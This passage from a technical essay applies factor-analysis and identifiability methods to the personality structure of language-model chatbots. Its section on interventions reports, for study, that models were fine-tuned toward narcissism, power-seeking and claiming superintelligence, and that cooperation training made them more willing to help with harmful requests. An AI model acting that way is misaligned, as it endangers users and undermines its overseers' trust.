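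By contrast, the five directions that Frising and Balcells found were close to perpendicular. The models and texts differed, but so did the method of calculating the directions. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations and w is the direction that best predicts a trait, the difference between the average activations at high and low levels of the trait points roughly along Cw. If two numbers in the activation each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, the perpendicular predictors (1, 0) and (0, 1) correspond to differences of (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. Two traits can therefore look independent or closely related in the same model, depending on the calculation.

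Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use imposed directions to measure a model's default personality. For each Big Five trait, they prompt the model to show the trait and to avoid it, and another model scores both sets of answers. They then calculate how far the neutral activation lies along the line from the "avoid" activation to the "show" activation. If the scores are 10 and 90 and the neutral activation is 30% of the way along, the model's score is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34. These scores changed less than questionnaire scores when Ma and colleagues varied the wording. This stability is an advantage, but a direction for engagement could give equally stable scores.

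One study, *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024), did start from the data, using the probabilities a model assigned to trait adjectives rather than its activations. The five largest components accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the study matched each one to a Big Five trait by comparing its adjectives with published human loadings. This is better evidence than finding a direction for a trait chosen in advance. But the components were still the directions of greatest variance for a particular set of adjectives, and the study matched them to traits afterwards.

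*Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) also tested an alternative to the Big Five, grouping 2,818 trait adjectives using a language-processing model's numerical representations of their meanings. The groups described differences between online communities poorly, while a Big Five model built from 50 adjectives described them well. This is a good reason to use the Big Five for that purpose, but it provides little evidence about how a chatbot's own behaviour is organised.

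### Does a model's behaviour determine its internal space?

Two models could give the same probability to every possible next token and still have different activations. At its last step, a typical language model calculates these probabilities from the products f(x)ᵀg(y), where f(x) represents the text so far and g(y) represents a candidate token. Let A be any invertible matrix. If we replace f by Af and g by (A⁻¹)ᵀg, then

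(Af)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = fᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀg = fᵀg

and every probability stays the same. This is the argument for rotational indeterminacy again, with the same freedom as oblique factors have before we fix their variances. For a representation with 8,192 dimensions, A has about 67 million entries.

*All or None* (2024) describes earlier proofs that limit this freedom. They show that if two such models give identical probabilities, have the same number of dimensions and meet a "diversity condition", their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear transformation. The condition requires, roughly, that a model's representations span the whole space. The paper extends the analysis to models that do not meet these requirements. The results concern the representation just before the output, but most persona directions come from middle layers.

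A linear transformation A can stretch the space and change its angles, so principal components and cosines between traits can change. But if A transforms every activation, it transforms the difference between two averages in the same way, and adding the transformed difference steers the transformed model exactly as before. This is another reason to follow Lu and colleagues' advice to define an axis by a contrast. Measuring how far an activation lies along the axis is less reliable, because that calculation uses angles.

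### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Like rotation to simple structure, it is designed to find a description in which most entries are zero. Researchers often hope that its features are the ones the model uses. If they are, retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point, or seed, should produce the same features.

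Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. They concluded that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activation space and not a complete list of what the model uses.

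In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing the activations and predicting text. But Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. By that standard, warmth and engagement in the circle of chatbot behaviours would count as the same feature.

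The unstable features together spanned much the same space in every run, though their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial 32-dimensional data made from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 packed into a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, because the autoencoders found the plane but divided it up differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

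Sparsity can therefore determine some axes. Stable features in GPT-2 were active on only 0.44% of tokens on average, and features that are almost always zero have the heavy tails that Rohe and Zeng's theorem requires. Personality axes may be harder to determine, because a model's warmth probably affects most of its replies to some degree, and related traits could easily share a plane, as the 20 artificial features did.

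A feature can be easy to name even if it doesn't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds, but automatically generated descriptions of them could still score highly. Armstrong and Soelberg similarly found that they could name factors made from random numbers.

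## When does finding the same factors again count as evidence?

Researchers who retrain a sparse autoencoder check which features reappear. Factor analysts similarly repeat a study with new respondents and compare the two sets of loadings. If a factor reappears, it was probably not an accident of the first sample. But the same factors can look different when their axes have been rotated, and they can also reappear for reasons that have little to do with how the respondents differ.

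### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Suppose that two studies use the same items, and that x and y are the loadings of those items on one factor from each study. The usual measure of similarity is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σᵢ xᵢ² × Σᵢ yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two factors' columns of loadings, so it runs from −1 to 1. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948, three years before the work by Ledyard Tucker that gave it its name. By convention, factors are considered fairly similar at values from 0.85 to 0.94 and equal at 0.95 or more. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge set these thresholds in 2006 by comparing the coefficient with experts' opinions of how similar factors were, rather than deriving them from statistical theory, as Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor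 Matching*.

The coefficient does not depend on the overall size of the loadings, so a factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 matches one with loadings of 0.4 and 0.3 perfectly. It also tends to be high when all the loadings are positive. Revelle's textbook chapter gives an example of six variables with loadings from 0.9 down to 0.4. If a second study found the same loadings in reverse order, φ would still be 0.87, even though the strongest item had become the weakest. A general factor on which every item loads positively will therefore often seem to replicate even if its strongest items have changed.

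Differences in scoring can cause the opposite error. If one team flips the reverse-keyed items before the analysis and another does not, identical factors can have a φ near zero. Lovik and colleagues propose adding up the absolute values of the products of the loadings instead. They tried this on 1,000 random subsets of a Flemish personality survey, 449 of which produced the five factors in a different order from the first subset. The two versions of the coefficient disagreed in 3,923 cases about whether a pair of factors matched, and the original was wrong in all but one.

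The absolute-value version of φ would be risky for language models because a trait and a response bias can differ only in the signs of their loadings on reverse-keyed items. If the loadings are equal in size and half of the items are reversed, φ between the trait and the bias is 0, but the absolute-value version is 1.

### One plane, two sets of axes

Suppose two teams study the circle of eight chatbot behaviours. One reports the factors warmth and assertiveness, and the other reports engagement and bluntness. For warmth and engagement, the products of the loadings add up to 1.81 and the squared loadings for each factor add up to 2.56, so φ is 1.81/2.56, or 0.71. The value is also 0.71 for assertiveness and bluntness. By the usual standard, neither factor has replicated, even though the two teams found identical correlations among the behaviours.

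On the circle, φ is the cosine of the angle between the axes. If two solutions are otherwise identical, rotating one by just over 18 degrees puts φ below the threshold for equality, and rotating it by 32 degrees puts φ below the threshold for fair similarity.

Target rotation, which psychologists often call Procrustes rotation, removes the turn. The analyst takes one team's loadings, B, as the target and finds the orthogonal matrix T that minimises the sum of squared differences between B and the other team's rotated loadings, ΛT. If UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of ΛᵀB, then T = UVᵀ. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* demonstrates the method by running varimax separately on data from New Zealand and Brazil, then rotating the Brazilian loadings towards the New Zealand ones. On the circle, T is a turn of 45 degrees, after which both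 factors score 1.0.

Even a perfect score is no reason to prefer the target's axes to any rotation of them. If we turn the target B by any orthogonal matrix Q, the best rotation becomes TQ, and the misfit between BQ and ΛTQ equals the misfit between B and ΛT. A target of engagement and bluntness would fit just as well as one of warmth and assertiveness. Target rotation tests whether two studies found the same factor space, but the analyst sets the axes by choosing the target.

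### How much agreement does target rotation create?

Even unrelated loadings agree to some extent after target rotation. For five factors with random loadings that average zero, the average congruence is about 0.33 with 30 items and 0.6 with ten, according to standard results on random matrices. A researcher can estimate this chance level for a particular study by shuffling the items in one loading matrix, rotating it to the target again, and repeating this many times. Shuffling keeps the signs and sizes of the real loadings, which matters if most are positive.

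Research on Eysenck's personality questionnaire shows why a baseline is needed. In 1985 Eysenck and his colleagues reported near-perfect agreement between British factors and those from 24 other countries, using an index that Henry Kaiser and two co-authors had devised. The next year, critics shuffled the loadings within each factor of an artificial data set and found that the index could reach 0.98. The index measured how far the axes had to turn to match as closely as possible, not how well they then matched. Two completely different sets of loadings could therefore score close to 1 if their axes needed only a small turn.

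Barrett, Petrides and colleagues (1998), in *The Eysenck Personality Questionnaire*, repeated the comparison for 34 countries using Tucker's coefficient. They calculated it once after target rotation and once with each country's factors rotated separately by oblimin. These are the averages for men:

| Factor | Kaiser's index | Congruence after target rotation | Congruence with separate rotations |
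|---|---|---|---|
| Psychoticism | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Extraversion | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Neuroticism | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Social desirability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Barrett and colleagues concluded that all four factors replicate. The evidence is strong for extraversion, where agreement between countries is equally high with or without rotation toward a target. It is weaker for psychoticism, Eysenck's name for a cold and aggressive disposition, where agreement falls below 0.85 when each country's factors are rotated separately. Some of that drop could come from comparing correlated factors instead of uncorrelated ones.

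Studies of language models should report agreement for both the factor space and the axes. For the factor space, this means the congruence after target rotation and the baseline from shuffled items. For the axes, it means the congruence when researchers rotate each data set by its own criterion and then match only the order and signs of the factors. On the circle, the two congruences would be 1.0 and 0.71. The congruence between random halves of one sample is also useful because it shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling error alone.

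Even axes that were rotated separately can agree because of the items the surveys use. If two surveys both include a ninth behaviour that duplicates comforting an upset user, varimax will select warmth and assertiveness as the axes in both. A survey with newly written items would be a stricter test. Tucker's coefficient cannot compare factors based on different items, so researchers would have to give both surveys to the same respondents and correlate the factor scores.

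### The dispute over the NEO-PI-R

The NEO-PI-R is a 240-item questionnaire that measures each of the Big Five traits through six narrower traits called facets. In *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (1996), Robert McCrae and colleagues fitted confirmatory models to the scores of 229 adults. The loadings approximated the expected five factors, but the fit indices were not high. They questioned some assumptions behind confirmatory analysis and proposed target rotation instead, which clearly recovered the five factors in Chinese and Japanese data.

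*Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population* (Fountoulakis, Siamouli and colleagues, 2014) found the same contrast within a single sample of 734 people, who took a revised version of the questionnaire. A confirmatory model in which each facet loaded only on its own trait fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.62 and an RMSEA of 0.10. After target rotation to American norms, the five factors had congruences between 0.94 and 0.97, each higher than 99% of the congruences obtained by rotating random data.

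The results are compatible because the two analyses test different claims. The confirmatory model fixes 120 of the 150 loadings at zero. In the rotated solution, eight of the 30 facets load above 0.4 in absolute value on a trait other than their own. Assertiveness, for example, loads 0.38 on extraversion and −0.51 on agreeableness. The American loadings include similar exceptions, so the congruence is high even though the confirmatory model fails. The Greek data therefore support the same five-dimensional space as the American data, but they count against a strict simple structure, which would have been a reason to prefer the Big Five axes within that space.

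The same issue has come up in research on animals. Michael Minkov argued in 2026 that the Big Five do not describe great apes well, because few traits loaded mainly on the same factor in apes as in people. Weiss (2026), in *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, replied that counting main loadings assumes simple structure, which even the NEO questionnaires lack, and recommended orthogonal target rotation. Target rotation handles secondary loadings better, but it cannot show that the human axes are the right ones for apes.

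Other psychologists thought that McCrae and colleagues had given up on confirmatory analysis too soon. Replication Index's *Evaluating the Structure of the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (2024) notes that even their most flexible model had a CFI of only 0.84, and attributes the poor fit mainly to the assumption that facets have nothing in common beyond the five traits. In fact, active people, for example, tend to strive for achievement more than their scores on the five traits would predict.

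The article presents a model that allows for such links and for secondary loadings, and fits it to four data sets. Most versions met the usual standard for RMSEA, and several came close to the standard for CFI. Many secondary loadings matched those from 1996. Anger, for example, was a blend of neuroticism and low agreeableness both times. This match is good evidence that the bad fit contained information about the facets. But the author reached the final model after "numerous iterations" on the same four data sets, so its fit is much weaker evidence for the axes.

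### Why the zeros have to come first

Confirmatory analysis can test axes because a loading is zero only at particular angles. In the example of rule-following and candour, behaviours of the same kind correlate at 0.65 and behaviours of different kinds at 0.33. Suppose a rival theory holds that following formatting instructions and flagging uncertain answers depend only on "carefulness", while keeping to stated limits and correcting earlier mistakes depend only on "modesty". The correlation between a careful behaviour and a modest one would then be the product of their loadings and the correlation between the two factors. It follows that

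r(formatting, limits) × r(flagging, correcting) = r(formatting, correcting) × r(flagging, limits)

because both sides contain the same four loadings and the square of the same factor correlation. In the data, the left side is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 and the right side is 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11, so the rival theory is wrong. The original theory puts the two rule-following behaviours on one factor and the two candour behaviours on the other. It predicts that two products of cross-factor correlations are equal, and both are 0.11.

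This test loses its force if researchers choose the zeros after seeing the data. Suppose a researcher analyses the circle and lets each behaviour load on only one of warmth and assertiveness. The model fits badly, so the researcher checks the software's list of changes that would improve the fit and lets the four behaviours that lie between the axes load on both. The model now fits perfectly and still has four zeros, two more than it needs to hold the axes in place, so it seems to have passed the test.

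A researcher who started with engagement and bluntness could allow second loadings for the other four behaviours and get an equally perfect fit. Each researcher would have confirmed the axes they started with. If they had instead published both patterns of zero loadings in advance and compared them on new data, they would have learned that neither fits better than the other.

The same objection applies to the revised NEO-PI-R model. It gave similar results in four data sets, so the large secondary loadings are probably not due to chance. But the author made every revision to a model that started from the Big Five, and did not revise a rotated alternative as many times.

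### Human factors in synthetic answers

Even if the space and the axes both replicate, a language model's factors may match human ones because the model has learned how traits correlate in people. *Beyond Persona Prompting* provides some of the clearest evidence that models have learned these correlations. The researchers calculated five factor scores for each of 15,775 people who had completed a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They then trained small additions to two language models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, to predict a person's answers to 30 of the items from those scores.

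To create synthetic respondents, they drew new sets of five scores with the same correlations as the human scores. They then factor-analysed the synthetic answers and compared the loadings with human ones:

| Source of the answers | Congruence with human factors |
|---|---|
| Trained model, 30 items used in training | 0.986 |
| Trained models, 20 other items | 0.85 and 0.87 |
| Smaller model with a written personality profile, same 20 items | 0.46 to 0.50 |
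| Small network without a language model, same 20 items | 0.40 |
| Smaller model with no information about traits, same 20 items | 0.28 |
| Random half of the human sample, compared with the other half, same 20 items | 0.988 |

The researchers acknowledge that they built in the five dimensions and their correlations. The informative result is that the models mostly applied the right dimension's score to items that were absent from the training. The small network received the same scores and a numerical summary of each item's wording but did far worse, so most of this ability must have come from the language models' original training. That training may have included the questionnaire itself, since its items and scoring key are public. The trained models also reached a congruence of about 0.80 on the BFI-2, which has different items but is also widely available.

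The study is not evidence for the Big Five axes over other axes in the same space. If the researchers had rotated the five scores before training, the additions could have learned to undo the rotation. The factors would still have come out near the Big Five, because the questionnaire's items were written to measure those traits and oblimin rotates the factors toward simple structure in those items.

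The researchers also checked whether the synthetic respondents reproduced known relationships between the Big Five and four other characteristics, including grit and self-esteem. The pattern of correlations matched published results at 0.87 on average, but a crude rule that good qualities go together and neuroticism goes with bad ones scored 0.82.

A stricter analysis estimated the effect of each trait while holding the other four constant. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit in all ten trained models, and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership, as in people. The expected trait was the strongest predictor of self-esteem in only five of the ten models, and of procrastination in only six. The models' answers therefore seem to reflect more than which traits are desirable, but desirability still distorts them. Openness correlated with grit at 0.37 among the synthetic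 respondents, but at only 0.08 among 4,029 people.

### Inferring one questionnaire from another

Language models can make similar inferences without special training. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, loneliness, personality and other topics. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the other six as that student. They repeated this for every student and every starting questionnaire, in 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

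Larger models came closer to the human pattern of correlations between questionnaires, but they also exaggerated it. Two correlations that differed by 0.10 in humans differed by about 0.15 in the largest instruction-tuned model. When Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for measurement error, the exaggeration in the larger models shrank but did not disappear.

Tucker's coefficient would not detect this kind of exaggeration. If a model multiplied every correlation and communality by 1.4, its loadings would grow by √1.4, or about 1.18, and its congruence with the human factors would still be 1. So φ can be high even when a model's characters are more stereotyped than real people.

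Hsu and colleagues also looked for the human pattern in the models' activations. They calculated an activation direction for each of 16 subscales by comparing high and low answers, then checked whether related subscales had similar directions. In the largest instruction-tuned model, the similarities correlated at 0.66 with the human correlations. In models without instruction tuning, this correlation never exceeded 0.14, even though some of them predicted the students' answers well, so the method may miss knowledge that a model uses. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that the models used these directions to answer.

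Studies that use persona prompts may find human factors again because the model infers a character's other traits from the prompt. If a prompt describes a lonely character, the model can infer that the character is probably less satisfied with life and answer that way. If so, repeating the study with more characters, or with another model trained on similar text, would reproduce the same factors. A model without a persona prompt could make such inferences too, especially if its earlier answers stay in the conversation.

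### How much of the structure is in word meanings?

Models might also reproduce human factors because related items use related words. Attempts to derive traits from word meanings suggest this is only part of the explanation. When *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* grouped 300 Big Five items by meaning, it found four of the traits but not extraversion. Among trait adjectives, the tightest group was words for inadequacy, such as "unlovable" and "incompetent".

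The paper also summarises two earlier studies. Cutler and Condon (2023) recovered extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness from the meanings of trait words, but not neuroticism or openness. Van der Linden and colleagues (2025) found a large general factor that ran from undesirable to desirable traits. The studies disagree about extraversion, so the Big Five do not follow automatically from word meanings. The distinction between desirable and undesirable traits appears more consistently, so a factor of general goodness is especially likely to be inherited from language.

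The match between activation directions and human correlations seems to depend on more than similar wording. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted for how similar the items were in meaning, the match fell by less than 0.03 in every model. The small network's poor results in the synthetic study also suggest this. A language model is trained on many descriptions of people, and it could learn from these that anxious people often sleep badly, even though "anxious" and "sleep" are not similar in meaning.

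People who rate animals also know how traits go together in humans, so they could impose the human structure on other species. But Weiss describes several results that differ from the human pattern. In ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees, five of six factors somewhat resembled the Big Five, but nine items loaded mainly on unexpected factors. "Lazy" implies irresponsibility in people, but in chimpanzees it was a sign of low energy. Ratings of bonobos and mountain gorillas produced no neuroticism factor.

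Raters who merely projected human traits onto the animals would probably not have produced these differences. Similarly, if the same departure from human factor structure recurs across unrelated language models, it is harder to attribute to knowledge about people than a close match with the Big Five would be.

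## Which study designs can fix the axes?

Repeating a study can confirm a factor space, but choosing axes within it requires data that would look different if other axes were the real ones. Strongly non-Gaussian scores would meet this requirement, though personality factors probably lack them. The table compares five other designs. Stated contrasts and comparisons of rotations let researchers draw conclusions without finding natural axes.

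| Design | Main assumption | Cost with language models | Result that would count against the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions | Loadings, and correlations between factors, stay the same | The same models answer the same items under several prompts | The factors' correlations change between conditions |
| Many interventions | Most interventions move only some of the real dimensions | Dozens of small training runs | The changes spread evenly or cluster between the axes |
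| Rival predictions | Each theory names behaviours that depend on one factor alone | New behavioural tests | The behaviours line up with the rival axes |
| Stated contrast | None about natural axes | Two sets of prompts or items | None, since the contrast makes no such claim |
| Several rotations | The list includes every serious rival | Computing time | The conclusion changes with the rotation |

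### Comparing the same models in several conditions

In 1944 the psychologist Raymond Cattell suggested that a second data set could determine the rotation. Suppose both sets have the same factors, but one factor accounts for more variance in the second set and another for less. On the right axes, each column of loadings in the second set is proportional to the same column in the first. Cattell called these columns "parallel proportional profiles". Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, developed the idea into parallel factor analysis, or PARAFAC, which fits several data sets at once.

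To see how this works, suppose that warmth and assertiveness are uncorrelated and that each has a variance of 1 when chatbots answer ordinary questions. We then tell every chatbot that its users are in distress. Some become much warmer than others, so the variance of warmth rises to 4, while that of assertiveness stays at 1. Engagement is (warmth + assertiveness)/√2 and bluntness is (assertiveness − warmth)/√2, so

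covariance of engagement and bluntness = (variance of assertiveness − variance of warmth)/2

The covariance between engagement and bluntness is zero in the first condition and −1.5 in the second. Each has a variance of 2.5 in the second condition, so they correlate at −0.6 (or 0.6 if we reverse bluntness). Only warmth and assertiveness are uncorrelated in both conditions.

The argument extends to more factors. Let C₁ = ΛD₁Λᵀ and C₂ = ΛD₂Λᵀ be the parts of the item covariances that the factors explain in the two conditions, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of factor variances. If there are as many items as factors, we can invert C₁, and

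C₂C₁⁻¹ = Λ(D₂D₁⁻¹)Λ⁻¹

The columns of Λ are therefore eigenvectors of C₂C₁⁻¹, meaning directions that this matrix scales without turning. Each column is scaled by the ratio of its factor's variances in the two conditions, which is 4 for warmth and 1 for assertiveness. The eigenvectors are unique if all the ratios differ, but if two factors have the same ratio, any mixture of their columns is also an eigenvector, so their axes can still be rotated.

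A proof by Robert Jennrich required as many conditions as factors. Harshman (1972), in *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1*, later proved that two conditions can fix any number of factors, provided that there are more items than factors and that each factor changes by a different percentage between the conditions. A prompt that simply makes all the models more extreme would not fix the axes, because it changes every factor by the same percentage.

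Unlike varimax, this method doesn't depend on which items are close in meaning. Adding a ninth behaviour to the circle of eight determined the varimax axes. It would not affect the axes this method finds, because the prompt stretches the models' positions on the factors, whichever items we use to measure them.

But two conditions cannot test the assumption behind the method, because some set of axes is always uncorrelated in both. Someone who believes in engagement and bluntness can say that the distress prompt made them correlate, and this fits the data just as well. A third condition provides a test. Suppose the variances of warmth and assertiveness become 1 and 3, and the two remain uncorrelated. Engagement and bluntness then correlate at +0.5. Their defender has to explain correlations of 0, −0.6 and +0.5, while warmth and assertiveness are uncorrelated in all three conditions. If warmth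 and assertiveness instead correlate in the third condition, that counts against the theory that they are the right axes.

Real factors may well correlate. Harshman and Lundy (1994) explain in *PARAFAC* that a more general version of the method still finds unique axes if the correlations between factors stay the same across conditions. If the correlations can change freely, the axes are undetermined again. When two factors are allowed a constant correlation, it takes three conditions to fix the axes and a fourth to test them.

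PARAFAC can also work directly on the scores, where it allows correlated factors. It models the score of respondent j on item i in condition k as

xᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₖᵣ + eᵢⱼₖ

where a is the item's loading on factor r, b is the respondent's position and c is the factor's size in that condition. This is a strong assumption, because a condition has to stretch every respondent's position on a factor by the same percentage. Analysing the covariances within each condition requires only that the factor's overall variance changes. Harshman and Lundy cite a study of personality from adolescence to middle age that used covariances for this reason, since people don't all change in proportion.

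Analysts should use covariances, not correlations, because computing correlations separately for each condition rescales every item and distorts the changes in size that the method relies on. They can safely standardise each item once, across all conditions together.

This kind of data is easier to collect from language models than from people. Psychologists have to bring participants back for each condition, and the participants may remember their earlier answers. With language models, a researcher can give the same 50 models the same items under ten prompts or in five languages, starting a new conversation each time. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can also serve as conditions if developers publish them.

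The main danger is that the loadings change as well. A very short answer may indicate coldness in ordinary conversation but obedience when the prompt asks for brevity. Translation can alter what an item measures, and an early checkpoint's answers may not depend on what the question means. Harshman and Lundy say that the axes need only be approximately stable, but that the solution becomes unstable or degenerate if they move too much between conditions. They recommend starting the search from six random positions and repeating the analysis on random halves of the data. Agreement between halves doesn't rule out changed loadings, so a researcher should also compare different subsets of the conditions.

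Harshman and Lundy's example uses counts of hand movements from people solving seven verbal and non-verbal tasks. One PARAFAC factor involves mainly the right hand and the other mainly the left. From a crossword to a figure-reconstruction task, the right-hand factor shrank by 30% and the left-hand factor tripled. They interpret the factors as the influence of the left and right halves of the brain, each of which controls the opposite hand. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would give one factor for total movement and another for its division between the hands, but they consider this alternative harder to reconcile with what neuropsychologists know. So the changes between tasks determined the axes, and knowledge from outside the data supported the choice.

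The changes also need to be large. With 50 separate respondents in each condition and perfectly measured factor scores, the axes in the warmth example would typically be off by 6 to 12 degrees. If the variance of warmth rose only to 1.5, the error would be about as large as if the angle were chosen at random.

### Looking for clusters among many interventions

A researcher might try to show that warmth is a real dimension by training a chatbot to be warmer without changing its assertiveness. As with steering vectors, success would be weak evidence, because someone else could write training examples that raise engagement and leave bluntness unchanged.

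The evidence would be stronger if many people trained models for unrelated purposes and most of the changes fell along a few lines. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) has the largest relevant data set. Hunter, Terry and colleagues tried to raise 24 traits, such as narcissism, cooperation and risk affinity, in three models. Their four methods were written instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. After each attempt, they measured all 24 traits. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the intended one.

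Hunter and colleagues then treated the altered versions of each model as respondents, 73 to 89 per model, and applied varimax to 19 of the traits. They kept three factors:

| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking |
| 2 | Agreeableness and caring about the user, versus punitiveness |
| 3 | Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics |

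Each model's factors had congruences of at least 0.92 with those of the other two models, while congruences in shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one model, although two of the three are versions of the same one. It is weaker evidence for the axes, because Hunter and colleagues chose the targets and used the same list each time. A list with several targets related to self-importance will produce many changes in that direction. Hunter and colleagues also removed test questions whose answers changed with several unintended traits, which made the measurements cleaner but could make the traits look more separate than they are.

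Their results also show why an intervention study needs a control. Some traits shifted whatever the target was, and this general drift alone predicted the side effects of fine-tuning fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.58). In one model, the drift was towards its state before post-training. A researcher who ignored this drift might mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for a personality dimension. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect before their factor analysis, and separately trained models on data designed to elicit nothing in particular.

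Training effects can also differ from what a correlation would suggest. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations on the study's transformed scale, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08, so training only one of two traits can't establish that they are opposite ends of a single dimension. Training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and more willing to help with harmful requests.

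In an earlier version of the project, Hunter and colleagues also checked whether the factors appeared in a model's activations. Fine-tuning shifted the activations in a similar direction whatever the trait, and this shared shift made up about half the length of each change. After they removed it, traits at opposite ends of a behavioural factor were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors, only empathy reappeared more clearly than chance would predict.

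### What sparse interventions can prove

Interventions that leave some dimensions unchanged can help us find the axes. Suppose four training runs change warmth and assertiveness by (2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −3). Half of these eight numbers are zero. On the axes for engagement and bluntness, the first change becomes (1.41, −1.41), and none of the eight numbers is zero. We can therefore look for the axes on which the changes contain the most zeros, even if we don't know what each run was meant to change.

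This resembles simple structure, except that the zeros are in the effects of interventions instead of the loadings of items. Researchers in causal representation learning, who try to recover hidden causes from complex data, have worked out when it succeeds. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, consider pairs of texts that differ in several unknown respects. They prove that the sparsest description recovers the directions of the underlying concepts, except for their order and scale, under these main assumptions:

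- The model represents concepts linearly, and the concepts that vary have independent directions.
- For any two of these concepts, some pairs of texts change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so they don't all fall into special combinations.

The theorem allows most concepts to change in every pair, and allows those changes to be correlated. But if every text that becomes warmer also becomes more assertive, no amount of data will separate warmth from assertiveness.

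Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They measured how strongly the recovered directions correlated with the true concepts, where 1 is perfect. On simple artificial data with correlated concepts, which met the method's assumptions by design, it scored 0.90, while ordinary sparse autoencoders scored between 0.50 and 0.58. On real texts about sycophancy, it scored 0.71 and the best alternative scored 0.63. On refusals, it scored 0.62, only slightly above the best alternative's 0.61.

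Other proofs use interventions that hold variables constant. Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, assume that each condition fixes an unknown subset of the hidden variables. A fixed variable has no variance, while a mixture of variables usually still has some, so the researcher looks for the axes with the fewest varying dimensions across conditions. Ten well-chosen conditions are enough for 32 hidden variables, whereas fixing one variable at a time would take 32 conditions.

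A prompt rarely makes every model exactly equally warm, so this theorem mostly shows researchers what to aim for. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows that with imperfect interventions, each recovered factor may still be a mixture of a few real ones. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) drops the linearity assumption but needs two interventions on each hidden variable. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) shows that interventions on unknown subsets of the hidden variables can identify those variables if the interventions have sparse effects.

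Training one personality trait probably always changes others at least slightly, but approximate sparsity might be enough to see clusters. If a run moves one dimension by 1 and another by 0.27, the ratio that Hunter and colleagues typically found, its direction is 15 degrees from the first axis. A plot could still show whether most runs lie near the warmth and assertiveness axes or halfway between them.

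The choice of interventions matters more than the choice of software. People who don't know the proposed axes should choose the interventions, or researchers should collect fine-tuned models that others made for translation, coding or customer service. Even then, a cluster may reflect how companies assemble training data. If every customer-service data set teaches politeness and deference together, models trained on them will change in both traits together, whether or not the two form a single dimension in the models. Clusters that appear across very different kinds of training are harder to explain this way.

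### Predictions on which rival axes disagree

Researchers can also choose a behaviour outside the factor analysis and test which axes predict it more simply. A linear predictor that uses every factor is equally accurate whichever axes are chosen, so competing theories have to make narrower predictions, as Eysenck's and Gray's did about learning.

Suppose that, under one theory, a chatbot's patience with confused users depends only on warmth and correlates with it at 0.5. Under a rival theory, patience depends only on engagement, also with a correlation of 0.5. Engagement is an equal blend of warmth and assertiveness, so under the rival theory patience should correlate at 0.35 with each of them. Under the first theory, its correlation with assertiveness should be 0, so measuring that correlation can help distinguish the two. With 50 unrelated models, the standard error of a correlation near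 zero is about 0.14, so a single behaviour would provide useful but not decisive evidence.

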